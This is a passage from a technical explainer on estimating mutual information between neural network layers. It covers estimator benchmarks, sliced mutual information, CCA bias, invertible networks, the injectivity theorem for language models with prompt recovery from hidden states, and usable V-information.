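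The theorem does not rule out accurate estimates of large values. A method can assume a particular type of distribution, as the Gaussian formula does, or give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest the second option. They propose training one model to predict *A* and another to predict *A* from *B*, then subtracting the second estimated entropy from the first. The result may be too high or too low.

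### Tests with known answers

Checking an estimator requires data whose mutual information is known. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) starts with distributions whose mutual information has an exact formula, such as the Gaussian, and distorts them with invertible maps, which leave the mutual information unchanged. It compares nine estimators on 40 such tasks, with 10,000 examples per test.

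Most estimators did well on Gaussian data and on pairs of single variables. Histograms and a kernel-based method became unusable once the two sides had four or more dimensions in total. KSG remained accurate for Gaussian variables when every unit was related to every other, but not when only a few units were related. In one task, two units of *A* each had a correlation of 0.8 with a partner in *B*, and all the other units were noise. The true value was 1.47 bits regardless of the number of noise units. KSG's estimate was about 70% of the true value with five units per side and about 10% with 25. Noise units affect the distances between examples as much as informative units do, so they largely determine which examples count as neighbours.

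Variational estimators were stable on this task because a critic can learn to ignore irrelevant units. They did less well when ten pairs of units shared the information. None of the estimators did well on Student distributions, which have more extreme values than a Gaussian. Much of the information in these distributions may be in regions that a sample rarely reaches.

The Gaussian formula with canonical correlations needed few examples and often did better than more flexible methods, even on some data that were not quite Gaussian. Czyż and colleagues conclude that testing estimators mainly on Gaussian data makes them look better than they are.

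### An invariant quantity with estimates that vary

Applying an invertible map to either variable does not change their mutual information, so any change in the estimate is error. In one test, Czyż and colleagues rotated each point in a plane by an angle that depended on its distance from the centre, which winds the data into a spiral. The map is easy to undo because rotation preserves the distance, which determines the angle. Yet the estimates generally got worse as the spiral got tighter. For Gaussian variables with three dimensions per side, variational estimates were accurate up to about 7.2 bits, but after a spiral map they were already inaccurate at 2.9 bits.

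Even maps applied to each unit separately can change the estimate greatly. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested MINDE, a newer estimator that learns to remove noise from *A* with and without access to *B*, then compares the results. For two 64-dimensional Gaussian vectors that shared 185 bits, MINDE's estimate was about 144 bits. When they stretched and squeezed each coordinate to make its distribution uniform, the estimate was only about 72 bits. Both estimates are far above the ln *N* limit for the 100,000 training examples, which is possible because MINDE's estimates come without a guarantee. With few examples, estimators of this type tended to overestimate mutual information.

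Because of this sensitivity, transforming the data first can improve the estimate. Kraskov and colleagues describe a case where KSG failed on the raw data but gave excellent results after they took the logarithm of both variables. Czyż and colleagues tried several ways of preparing data, but none was consistently better than the others.

Anyone estimating mutual information must therefore still decide which changes to a layer the measure should ignore. KSG relies on distances, so stretching a single unit can change its estimate. Standardizing every unit undoes such a stretch, but not one along a direction that mixes several units. A KSG or MINE estimate may be higher for one layer than for another because the layer shares more information, or only because the shape of its activations is easier for the estimator to handle.

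### Images and compressed images

Foresti and colleagues also built tests from real images. Some tests pair two random images of the same class. If the images share only their class and each shows it clearly, their mutual information with ten equally common classes is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Earlier benchmarks applied the same idea to text. Other tests control how strongly the brightness of the two images is related. The table gives the errors of four estimators in bits.

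| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, paired by class | 3.3 | too slow | 0.6 | too slow | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits, related brightness | 7.2 | too slow | 3.3 | too slow | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, compressed to 16 numbers | 3.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, compressed to 512 numbers | 3.3 | too slow | 0.03 | 0.04 | unstable |

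MINE missed almost half of the information about brightness, although brightness is a single number. The variational estimators failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 photographs but were nearly perfect once a trained image network had compressed the photographs. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first even for neural estimators. But these tests suit compression unusually well, because the shared information is only the class. By the data processing inequality, compressing layers can only remove information, and with real layers nobody knows beforehand what they share.

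Other recent results on images are more encouraging. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) paired a rotated and rescaled digit with another image of the same digit covered in noise. Its estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the true value was 3.3. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) used 32 × 32 black-and-white images of rectangles in which only four underlying numbers varied. It reports accurate estimates from 100,000 examples where competing methods failed, though it was testing its own method.

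All these images have many pixels but share simple information, such as a class, a brightness or a few coordinates. Two wide layers may share many features at once, so success on these images is only weak evidence that the estimators would work on such layers.

### Sliced mutual information

Sliced mutual information avoids high dimensions by comparing random one-dimensional summaries of the layers. We choose a random direction θ in *A* and another, φ, in *B*, and project every example onto them. This gives two single numbers per example, whose mutual information KSG can estimate well. The sliced value is the average over all pairs of directions:

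$$SI(A;B)=\mathbb E_{\theta,\varphi}\bigl[I(\theta^{\top}A;\;\varphi^{\top}B)\bigr]$$

Like ordinary mutual information, sliced mutual information is zero only if the layers are independent. Rotating a layer doesn't change it, because the directions onto which the layer is projected are random. But stretching a layer does change it, so it is not invariant to all invertible linear maps, let alone nonlinear ones. In this respect, it resembles CKA.

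Sliced mutual information also violates the data processing inequality, so processing a layer can increase it. Supporters have seen this as an advantage, because they take an increase to mean that a linear decoder can extract the information more easily. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, argue that the measure increases mainly when information is repeated.

Suppose two Gaussian layers have 100 units each, and each unit has a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart but is independent of all the others. The layers share about 120 bits. Two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the layers' projections onto them are almost uncorrelated. Semenenko and colleagues show that for *d* such units the sliced value is at most 3/(*d* − 1) nats, or about 0.04 bits here, even as the correlations approach 1. If every unit in each layer is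 replaced with a copy of that layer's first unit, the mutual information falls to 1.2 bits and the sliced value rises to the same figure, because every projection of a layer is now a multiple of its first unit.

They found the same reversal in an experiment with five nearly identical units. They rescaled the units in two ways, added the same amount of noise each time, and measured how much the noisy version revealed about the original. When they removed the correlations between the units, the mutual information was 10.8 bits and the sliced value 0.2. When they only gave each unit a variance of 1, the mutual information was 4.4 bits and the sliced value 2.6.

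In published studies that compare layers by sliced mutual information, a lower value for a wider layer may reflect its width, or less repetition among its units, instead of weaker dependence. Averaging over projections onto two or three dimensions at a time did not prevent the value from levelling off in tests by Semenenko and colleagues. Choosing the best directions instead of random ones doesn't solve the problem either. For Gaussian layers, the best single pair of directions gives only the information in the first canonical correlation. Semenenko and colleagues have exact formulas only for Gaussian variables, and they tested the levelling-off numerically on artificial distributions, so their work doesn't show how severe these effects are for real activations.

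### Sampling error in correlation and CCA

Pearson correlation is much easier to estimate than mutual information. For Gaussian variables, its standard error with *N* examples is about (1 − *r*²)/√*N*. With 10,000 examples, this is 0.01 for unrelated units and 0.002 for units with a correlation of 0.9. The error doesn't depend on how many other units the layers have.

Converting a correlation to bits can magnify a small error. If we overestimate a correlation of 0.9 by 0.0005, the Gaussian formula gives 0.003 bits too many. For a correlation of 0.999, the same error adds half a bit. Foresti and colleagues point out that at a correlation of 0.999999, or about 9.5 bits, rounding to 32-bit numbers alone makes the result unreliable.

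The upward bias of canonical correlation for wide layers, described earlier, is a more serious problem. It arises because CCA finds the combinations of units that correlate most strongly in the sample. The table shows the values to expect for two unrelated Gaussian layers with 100 units each, where all the true values are zero.

| Examples | Mean squared canonical correlation | Largest canonical correlation | Mutual information by the Gaussian formula (bits) |
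|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 1 | infinite |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | about 0.6 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | about 0.06 | 0.07 |

With 200 examples, the largest correlation has to be 1. Centering leaves 199 dimensions, and the columns of each layer span 100 of them, so the two layers must share at least one direction.

*Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, warns that canonical correlations tend to rise as one adds variables, so they can't show which of two analyses is better if the sets of variables differ in size. This applies to layers of different widths. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that small disturbances can also change the result of CCA considerably if a layer varies much more in some directions than in others. SVCCA reduces both problems by dropping the directions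 with the least variance.

The upward bias is easy to detect by shuffling the examples of one layer, as Gröger and colleagues did for other measures. One can also choose the weights on half of the examples and measure the correlations on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half don't inflate them.

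## Networks whose layers keep all of their input

If no layer of a network maps two different inputs to the same activations, the mutual information between its layers can be calculated exactly from the inputs alone, without estimation. Kornblith and colleagues used such networks as an argument against mutual information, since every pair of layers gets the same score. A theorem from 2025 implies that ordinary language models also have this property, at least in exact arithmetic, though in 2019 it seemed like a special case that someone had to build on purpose.

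### An image classifier that runs backwards

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that one can run backwards from its last hidden layer to the original image. Each block of the network works on two halves of the activations, *x* and *x̃*. Leaving aside a step that only reorders values, it computes

$$x_{j+1}=\tilde x_j,\qquad \tilde x_{j+1}=x_j+F(\tilde x_j)$$

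The function *F* is a short stack of convolutions and ReLU units, and it doesn't have to be invertible. To undo a block, one reads *x̃ⱼ* from the first half of the output, computes *F(x̃ⱼ)* again and subtracts it from the second half. If *F* squares its input, for instance, the pair (3, 2) becomes (2, 7). The 2 can be read directly from the output, and 7 − 2² recovers the 3, even though squaring loses the sign of a number.

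Most convolutional networks also lose information when they shrink the image, for example by keeping only the largest of four neighbouring activations. The i-RevNet moves the four neighbours into four separate channels instead. It discards information only after the last block, when it averages each channel over all positions and computes the class scores. In one version, this averaging turns 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the input image contains, into 3,072.

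The table compares two versions of the i-RevNet with a ResNet and the RevNet, an earlier design that is only partly invertible. The error is the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

| Network | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, widened | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, as wide as the input | 29 million | 26.7% |

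The widened i-RevNet was as accurate as the ResNet but had seven times as many parameters. An i-RevNet with about as many parameters as the ResNet had an error two percentage points higher, though Jacobsen and colleagues tried few settings and thought that more tuning would narrow the gap. Invertible networks may therefore need more parameters to reach the same accuracy. But the result is strong evidence that a network can classify new images well without its hidden layers discarding information about the input, contrary to what the information bottleneck theory had suggested.

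Jacobsen and colleagues propose a different explanation for good classification, in which successive layers draw images of the same class together and make the classes easier to separate with a linear boundary. Neither change requires merging any images. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that the inverse is very sensitive, so in many directions a tiny change to the last hidden layer greatly changes the reconstructed image. Some large differences between images therefore become tiny differences in that layer, and a little noise would erase them. A defender of the bottleneck theory could still say that the network compresses its input when the layer is read with limited precision.

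### Why two prompts almost never share a state

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies decoder-only Transformers, the usual architecture for language models that write text. In these models, the activation vector at each position depends only on the tokens at that position and earlier ones. The vector at the last position, called the last-token state, therefore depends on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

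They proved that if the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, then with probability one no two prompts have the same last-token state in the final layer, before training or after any finite number of training steps. This holds even though parts of a Transformer can merge different vectors. Layer normalization, for example, subtracts a vector's mean, so adding 5 to all its entries doesn't change the output. But the theorem concerns only the vectors that actual prompts produce. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and a collision would require two of their vectors to be exactly equal.

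The proof relies on real-analytic functions, which equal their own power series in a neighbourhood of every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions. Transformers consist of such functions, provided that their activation function is one too, as the common GELU is. For a fixed prompt *s*, the state *r(s; θ)* is then a real-analytic function of the weights θ, and so is the squared distance between the states of two prompts:

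$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero (a set without volume), so it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, some weights make the last state record the last token and its position. If the prompts differ earlier, some weights make an attention head copy the first differing token to the last position.

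A model with one weight shows why the condition matters. If it outputs θ² for one prompt and θ + 2 for another, the outputs are equal only when θ is −1 or 2, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either. But if the outputs are max(θ, 0) and max(2θ, 0), which are not real-analytic at zero, they differ for every positive θ and are equal for every negative one, so a random weight could easily cause a collision.

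This argument covers one pair of prompts. There are finitely many pairs, so the set of weights that cause any collision also has zero volume.

Training could still move the weights into that set. With the loss θ²/2 and a step size of 1, for example, one step of gradient descent takes every starting weight to exactly 0. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out for Transformers, assuming step sizes between 0 and 1. They treat a training step as a map from old weights to new ones:

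$$\theta\;\mapsto\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The determinant of this map's Jacobian measures how much the step expands or shrinks small volumes. It is also a real-analytic function of the weights and is nonzero for at least one setting of them, so it is zero only on a set of zero volume. A step can therefore stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set of zero volume. The same holds for every later step, including steps that use small batches of examples.

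The theorem concerns the final layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to the last-token states of each layer separately. For any layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or almost no weights cause collisions. The token embeddings are an example of the first case. They come before the first attention step, so the last position contains only its own token, and "the cat" and "a cat" have the same last-token vector. Attention then brings in the earlier tokens.

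### Collision tests and exact recovery

To test the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed text collection. They compared the last-token states of all pairs of prompts, about 5 billion, in models that included GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions in any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. Distances also grew with depth in other models tested by von Strauss, who attributes this mainly to longer activation vectors in deeper layers, since distances relative to vector length stayed about the same.

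Random prompts are an easy test because they usually have little in common. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They counted more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model and again found no collisions.

They then recovered prompts from activations with an algorithm called SIPIT. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps this token and repeats the search at each later position. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a prompt of 20 tokens takes at most about a million trials, whereas testing whole prompts would take up to 50,000²⁰.

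SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small exactly, including ten that were random strings of tokens. It uses gradients to choose promising tokens to try, so it took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes per prompt.

The algorithm needs the model's weights and a layer's states at all positions. The theorem implies that the last-token state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from that state to future work.

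A separate group, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), repeated the recovery in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They ran the published SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts and recovered all of them. Their own method searches freely among vectors and chooses an actual token only at the end of each search. It recovered 66.9% of prompts with its standard settings and 97.5% with longer searches and more candidates. Most of its errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. Each prompt could be determined from its states, so the difference in success came only from the search.

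### One score for every pair of layers

Let *S* be a prompt drawn at random, and let *A* and *B* be its last-token states in two layers to which the theorem applies. The prompt determines each state, and each state determines the prompt. All three entropies in the formula for mutual information are therefore equal to the entropy of the prompt:

$$I(A;B)=H(A)+H(B)-H(A,B)=H(S)+H(S)-H(S)=H(S)$$

If there are 100,000 equally likely prompts, any two layers, whether neighbouring or distant, share log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. This holds even if the layers come from two different models and one or both are untrained. Mutual information therefore can't rank pairs of layers in these models or show which layer of one model corresponds to a given layer of another. The ratio of mutual information to joint entropy doesn't help either, because it is always 1.

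Information about the next token, *Y*, doesn't change with depth either. Since *A* and *S* determine each other, they carry the same information about anything else:

$$I(Y;A)=I(Y;S)$$

All these layers stay at the same point on the information plane throughout training. An untrained model's states contain as much information about the next token as a trained model's, even though the trained model predicts that token far better.

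This constant is the true value for the whole distribution of prompts, so more data would not change it, unlike the log₂ *n* bits that counting gives for a finite sample of *n* distinct vectors. *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, estimates the mutual information between each layer's states and those of layer 0. If both sets of states identify the text, any difference between layers in these estimates must come from the estimator.

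### Where the guarantee ends

The proof needs a finite set of inputs because it adds up the collision sets of all pairs. Continuous inputs such as images form uncountably many pairs, whose collision sets could together fill the whole space of weights. Nikolaou and colleagues leave Transformers for images and music as an open problem.

Networks with ReLU units are also not strictly covered, because ReLU has a corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the activation functions in modern language models are all real-analytic. Von Strauss adds that common training practices, such as clipping large gradients or updating weights at low precision, fall outside the assumptions about training.

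The theorem's most important restriction is that it assumes real numbers, while computers store only a limited number of digits. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes up to 17 bits, and specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes up to about 68,000 bits. Its last-token state consists of 4,096 numbers, which hold 65,536 bits if the computer stores each in 16 bits. There are more prompts of this length than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, however, so the limit doesn't imply that any two texts a person might write share one.

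Rounding a network's weights has a different effect from rounding its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 bits and to 4 bits and again found no collisions among their prompts. The theorem gives no guarantee for rounded weights, because they lie on a grid, which has no volume. But the rounded weights still define a fixed network that computes its activations at higher precision, and rounding the weights doesn't force two different activations to become equal.

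Rounding the activations does merge nearby values. von Strauss rounded the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. He also derived a condition under which rounding is safe. If the rounded values are δ apart, no activation moves by more than δ/2, so a state with *d* units moves by at most √*d* · δ/2. Two states that were originally a distance *m* apart can't meet if each moves by less than *m*/2, which gives

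$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}$$

where *m* is the smallest distance between any two states. In his experiment, the largest activation in a layer set the spacing. If that activation is 150, 4-bit rounding puts the values 20 apart, and every activation between −10 and 10 becomes zero. This helps to explain why collisions occurred in deep layers even though states there are further apart.

Even so, the collisions would hardly affect mutual information. If all 1,713 pairs had occurred in one layer among 100,000 equally likely prompts, they would have lowered the layer's entropy by at most 0.03 bits, from 16.61 to 16.58. Rounding the activations much more coarsely would lower the entropy further, but the score would then depend on the rounding, just as it depends on the choice of bins when activations are binned.

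### An earlier study that found information loss

Before the theorem, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had reported in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that the layers of a language model gradually lose information about the current token. They compared three Transformers with the same architecture, training data and starting weights but different tasks. The language model predicted the next token from the preceding ones. The masked model used the context on both sides to restore tokens that the researchers had hidden or replaced. The third model translated English into German, and they analysed only its encoder, which processes the English sentence.

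Each model had six layers with 512 units per position. Voita, Sennrich and Titov took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped their state vectors in each layer into 10,000 clusters. They used clusters because binning every unit separately was not feasible, since even two bins per unit give 2⁵¹² combinations. They then computed the mutual information between the token and the cluster its state belonged to.

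This value fell from layer to layer in the language model, but much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first and recovered in the top two layers. Information about the token the model had to predict rose with depth in the language model and the masked model. Voita and colleagues describe the language model as losing information about the past while it forms a prediction of the future.

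As a check, they counted how many of each state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same token. The curves closely resembled those for mutual information. States of "is", "are", "was" and "were", for example, became mixed in the higher layers of the language model.

The theorem leads to a different interpretation of the language model's results. The state *h* at any position identifies all the tokens up to that position, including the current one, *x*. The exact mutual information *I(x;h)* is therefore *H(x)* in every layer. Since the state determines the cluster *C*, one can split this constant into two parts:

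$$H(x)=I(x;C)+I(x;h\mid C)$$

Voita and colleagues measured the first part, the information about the token in differences between clusters. If it falls, the information in differences within clusters must rise by the same amount. The fall came from a change in which occurrences lay close together. The number of clusters didn't cause it, since 10,000 clusters are enough to give each of the 1,000 tokens ten of its own.

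For example, suppose each layer has two units, and the current token and the predicted next token are each −1 or 1, independently and equally often. In an early layer, the first unit is 10 times the current token and the second equals the prediction. Sorting this layer's states into two clusters separates them by current token, so the cluster carries 1 bit about the current token. In a later layer, the first unit equals the current token and the second is 10 times the prediction. The clusters now separate the states by prediction and carry 0 bits about the current token. In both layers, the sign of the first unit gives the current token exactly.

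The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the language model Voita and colleagues used, because it follows the original Transformer design, which uses ReLU. Still, exact collisions seem an unlikely explanation for a steady fall across layers. Each layer adds its result to the state it received, so two states that become identical inside the ReLU units can still differ after the layer. The nearest-neighbour check also measures which states are close, so it would show the same fall without any collisions.

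The theorem does not cover the masked model or the translation encoder, because both read the context in both directions. When a mask replaces a token, the model can only infer the token's identity from the context. Voita and colleagues gave the masked model unaltered text in their main comparison, but a position could still, in principle, lose the identity of its token and later recover it from neighbouring positions that had recorded it. The data processing inequality allows this because it applies to whole layers, not to single positions. It is therefore unclear whether the dip in the masked model was a real loss or another change in clustering.

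Because mutual information is hard to estimate, Voita and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) for the rest of their analysis. They compared more than 100,000 token states at a time, so chance correlations between layers of 512 units should have been very small. Training models for different tasks made them differ much more than changing only their starting weights did. The masked model and the translation encoder were more similar to each other than either was to the language model.

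They also used PWCCA to measure how much the states changed from one layer to the next. The changes became steadily smaller with depth in the translation encoder, but not in the other two models. Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones throughout the translation encoder and in the lower layers of the language model. Exact mutual information could not have revealed any such differences within the language model if its states never collide.

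### Information curves from large language models

Later studies of larger language models also report information that changes from layer to layer or during training. Most measure a coarser or noisier version of the states, sometimes deliberately. For example, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) first converts states into a small set of discrete codes because estimates from the original vectors vary too much.

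In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a JPEG file. They followed the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 7B through training and estimated how much information its states carried about the input and about the text that followed. The model first gained information, then slowly lost information about the input, as information bottleneck theory had predicted. Smaller models had difficulty compressing later in training.

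Their estimator replaces fixed bins with random directions. It scales every state to length 1 and calculates its cosine with each of *n* directions *wᵢ*. These cosines become probabilities:

$$p_i(z)=\frac{e^{\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon}}$$

Averaging the probabilities over all states gives an overall distribution, and averaging them over the occurrences of each token gives a distribution for that token. The estimate is the entropy of the overall distribution minus the average entropy of the token distributions, divided by log *n* and averaged over the model's layers. Before the division, the difference is exactly the mutual information between the token and a direction drawn at random with these probabilities. The estimator therefore adds noise to its measurement of each state, and the temperature ε controls the amount.

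The estimate can fall sharply even when no states merge. In an example with two equally common tokens, two opposite directions and ε = 1, suppose the tokens' states point exactly along the two directions. Their cosines with the first direction are then 1 and −1, and the estimate before scaling is 0.47 bits. If the states turn until these cosines are 0.1 and −0.1, the estimate falls to 0.007 bits. The two states are still different, so anyone who could read them exactly could tell the tokens apart without error.

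Conklin and colleagues also had to simplify the input. Because most long contexts occur only once in their data, they usually labelled each state with a single token and sometimes with two or three. Their "forgetting" therefore means that a noisy reading of a state's direction carries less information about nearby tokens. This can happen even when the exact state identifies the whole prompt. Still, across six families of models, the ratio of information about the output to information about the input correlated with performance on six benchmarks. However, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) found in *TAPIOCA* that entropy compression and bottleneck effects alone did not predict when removing layers would improve a model.

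In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) estimated how much information each layer carries about the correct next token. This estimate and the model's accuracy moved in opposite directions. They trained GPT-2 Small to continue number sequences that wrap around at 13, like hours on a 13-hour clock, and also tested it on sequences that wrap around at other numbers. They measured accuracy at each layer by making the model answer directly from that layer.

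| Layer | Estimated information about the answer | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1883 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.2721 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.2475 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.0188 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

The estimate peaked at layer 10, where accuracy on unfamiliar sequences was also highest. Chang and colleagues conclude that the intermediate layers hold the most general information and that the last layers turn to memorization. But the low estimate for layer 12 can't be its actual information about the answer. The familiar sequences have 13 equally likely answers, or 3.70 bits of entropy. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that can remain when a guess from *Z* is wrong with probability *e*:

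$$H(Y\mid Z)\;\le\;H_2(e)+e\log_2 12$$

Here *H₂(e)* is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. At an error rate of 6.8%, the right-hand side is 0.60 bits, so layer 12 must carry at least 3.1 bits about the answer.

The reason is the estimator, which uses the same kind of Gaussian kernel as CKA. It builds a table of similarities between the states and computes an entropy from the table's eigenvalues, so states that lie close together count as partly the same. For two equally common states of length 1, this entropy is 0.99 bits if they point in opposite directions but only 0.03 bits if they are 0.1 apart. When the entropy is low, the estimate of mutual information must also be low. The estimate may therefore fall at layer 12 because the states moved closer together or because they became arranged less like the embeddings of the correct tokens. The falling accuracy on unfamiliar sequences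 is separate evidence that the last layers generalize less well.

Claims about how much text a layer can hold need similar caution. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of states in Llama 3.2-1B at positions up to the 1,024th token. The estimates rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off, at longer lengths in deeper layers. The paper interprets the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, beyond which a layer discards or distorts information. But if each state identifies all the preceding text, the exact entropy of the states keeps growing as long as new tokens are not fully predictable. The plateau would then be a property of the estimate or of the binary code used to compute it.

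Mutual information can still distinguish layers when it compares variables that lose information. One such variable is the choice of subnetworks, or experts, in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer sends a token to only a few of its many experts. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) counted these choices in a model with 24 layers and computed the mutual information between the choices in each pair of layers. The first seven layers shared much information with one another, while layers around the eleventh shared less with both early and late layers. The choices are discrete and part of the model's own computation, so this comparison needed no bins or added noise.

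## Measuring what a decoder can recover from a layer

Mutual information counts everything a decoder could recover if it could undo any invertible map, however complicated. Every pair of layers therefore gets the same score in a language model that never gives two different inputs the same state. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead limit the decoder to a family chosen in advance, such as all linear classifiers, and measure how much a representation helps the best decoder in that family.

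Call the family 𝒱 and the quantity to predict *Y*. A decoder *f* receives a representation *a* and assigns a probability *f[a](y)* to each possible value *y*. The 𝒱-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family can reach, either with the representation or with no input at all (written ∅):

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 f[a](y)\bigr],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\bigr]$$

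Usable information, or 𝒱-information, is the improvement that comes from seeing the representation:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid A)$$

Xu and colleagues require that a decoder always be allowed to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

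### Encrypted messages and one-way functions

Suppose an opponent sends long messages, half of which order an attack and half a retreat, and encrypts them with a public key that everyone knows. Different messages give different ciphertexts, so a ciphertext determines the order and has 1 bit of mutual information with it. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the order by encrypting every possible message until one matched. But if the family of decoders contains only programs that a real computer could finish running, the best of them guesses the order hardly better than a coin flip and recovers about 0 bits.

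Decryption raises the usable information from about 0 bits to 1, an increase that the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that the inequality still holds for mutual information, because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

Layers of a network can do the same. Let *u* and *v* be independent fair bits and let the label be *u* xor *v*. One layer has the units (*u*, *v*). The next has two ReLU units, max(*u* − *v*, 0) and max(*v* − *u*, 0), whose sum is the label. The table gives the information in bits for the family of linear classifiers.

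| Layer | Mutual information with the input | Mutual information with the label | Usable information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*u*, *v*) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two ReLU units | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The second layer merges the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), which loses half a bit of information about the input but lets a linear classifier improve from chance to near certainty.

Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. For a family of fast programs, the primes therefore give far more usable information about the product than the product gives about the primes.

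A restricted family also makes estimation easier. For linear decoders with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that does not depend on the number of units. If all vectors have length at most 1, a million examples keep the error below 0.04 nats with 98% probability, on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. The bound applies only to the chosen family, so the limits on estimating mutual information still hold.

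### Linear decoders, regression and canonical correlation

To compare two layers, we can let *Y* be the whole of layer *B*. Suppose each decoder predicts a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a linear function of *A* plus a constant and whose variance is fixed at 1/2 per unit. Its loss in nats is then the squared error plus a constant. Without *A*, the best prediction is the average of *B*, and the squared error is the total variance of *B*. The usable information is therefore

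$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to B)=\mathrm{Var}(B)-\min_{W,c}\mathbb E\,\lVert b-Wa-c\rVert^2=R^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(B)$$

where *R*² is the share of variance that linear regression explains. An invertible linear map of *A* doesn't change this value, because the regression weights can undo it. Stretching one direction of *B* does change it, since errors in that direction then count for more.

If we remove these differences in variance by making the units of *B* uncorrelated with variance 1, the regression explains

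$$R^2=\frac1q\sum_i\rho_i^2$$

where *q* is the number of units in *B* and ρᵢ are the canonical correlations. For layers of equal width, this is the mean squared canonical correlation. CCA thus measures what a linear decoder can recover when every direction of the target matters equally, while ordinary regression favours the directions that vary most.

Linear recovery can be asymmetric too. Suppose one layer is the five-value unit *x* and another is the pair (*x*, *x*²). A linear decoder recovers *x* perfectly from the pair. A linear decoder from *x* to the pair recovers *x* but nothing of *x*², so *R*², the share of the pair's total variance it recovers, is 2/(2 + 2.8), or about 0.42.

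CKA corresponds to a narrower family of decoders. Almudévar and Ortega computed *R*² between layers of fully connected networks for decoders that could only rotate and uniformly rescale. These values accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA but 65% of the variation in SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega attribute the weaker match to the directions that SVCCA drops. Another likely reason is that SVCCA allows the remaining directions to be stretched by different amounts, which these decoders cannot do.

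As with CCA, wide layers can fit chance patterns in a sample, so usable information should be measured on separate test examples.

### How powerful a probe should be

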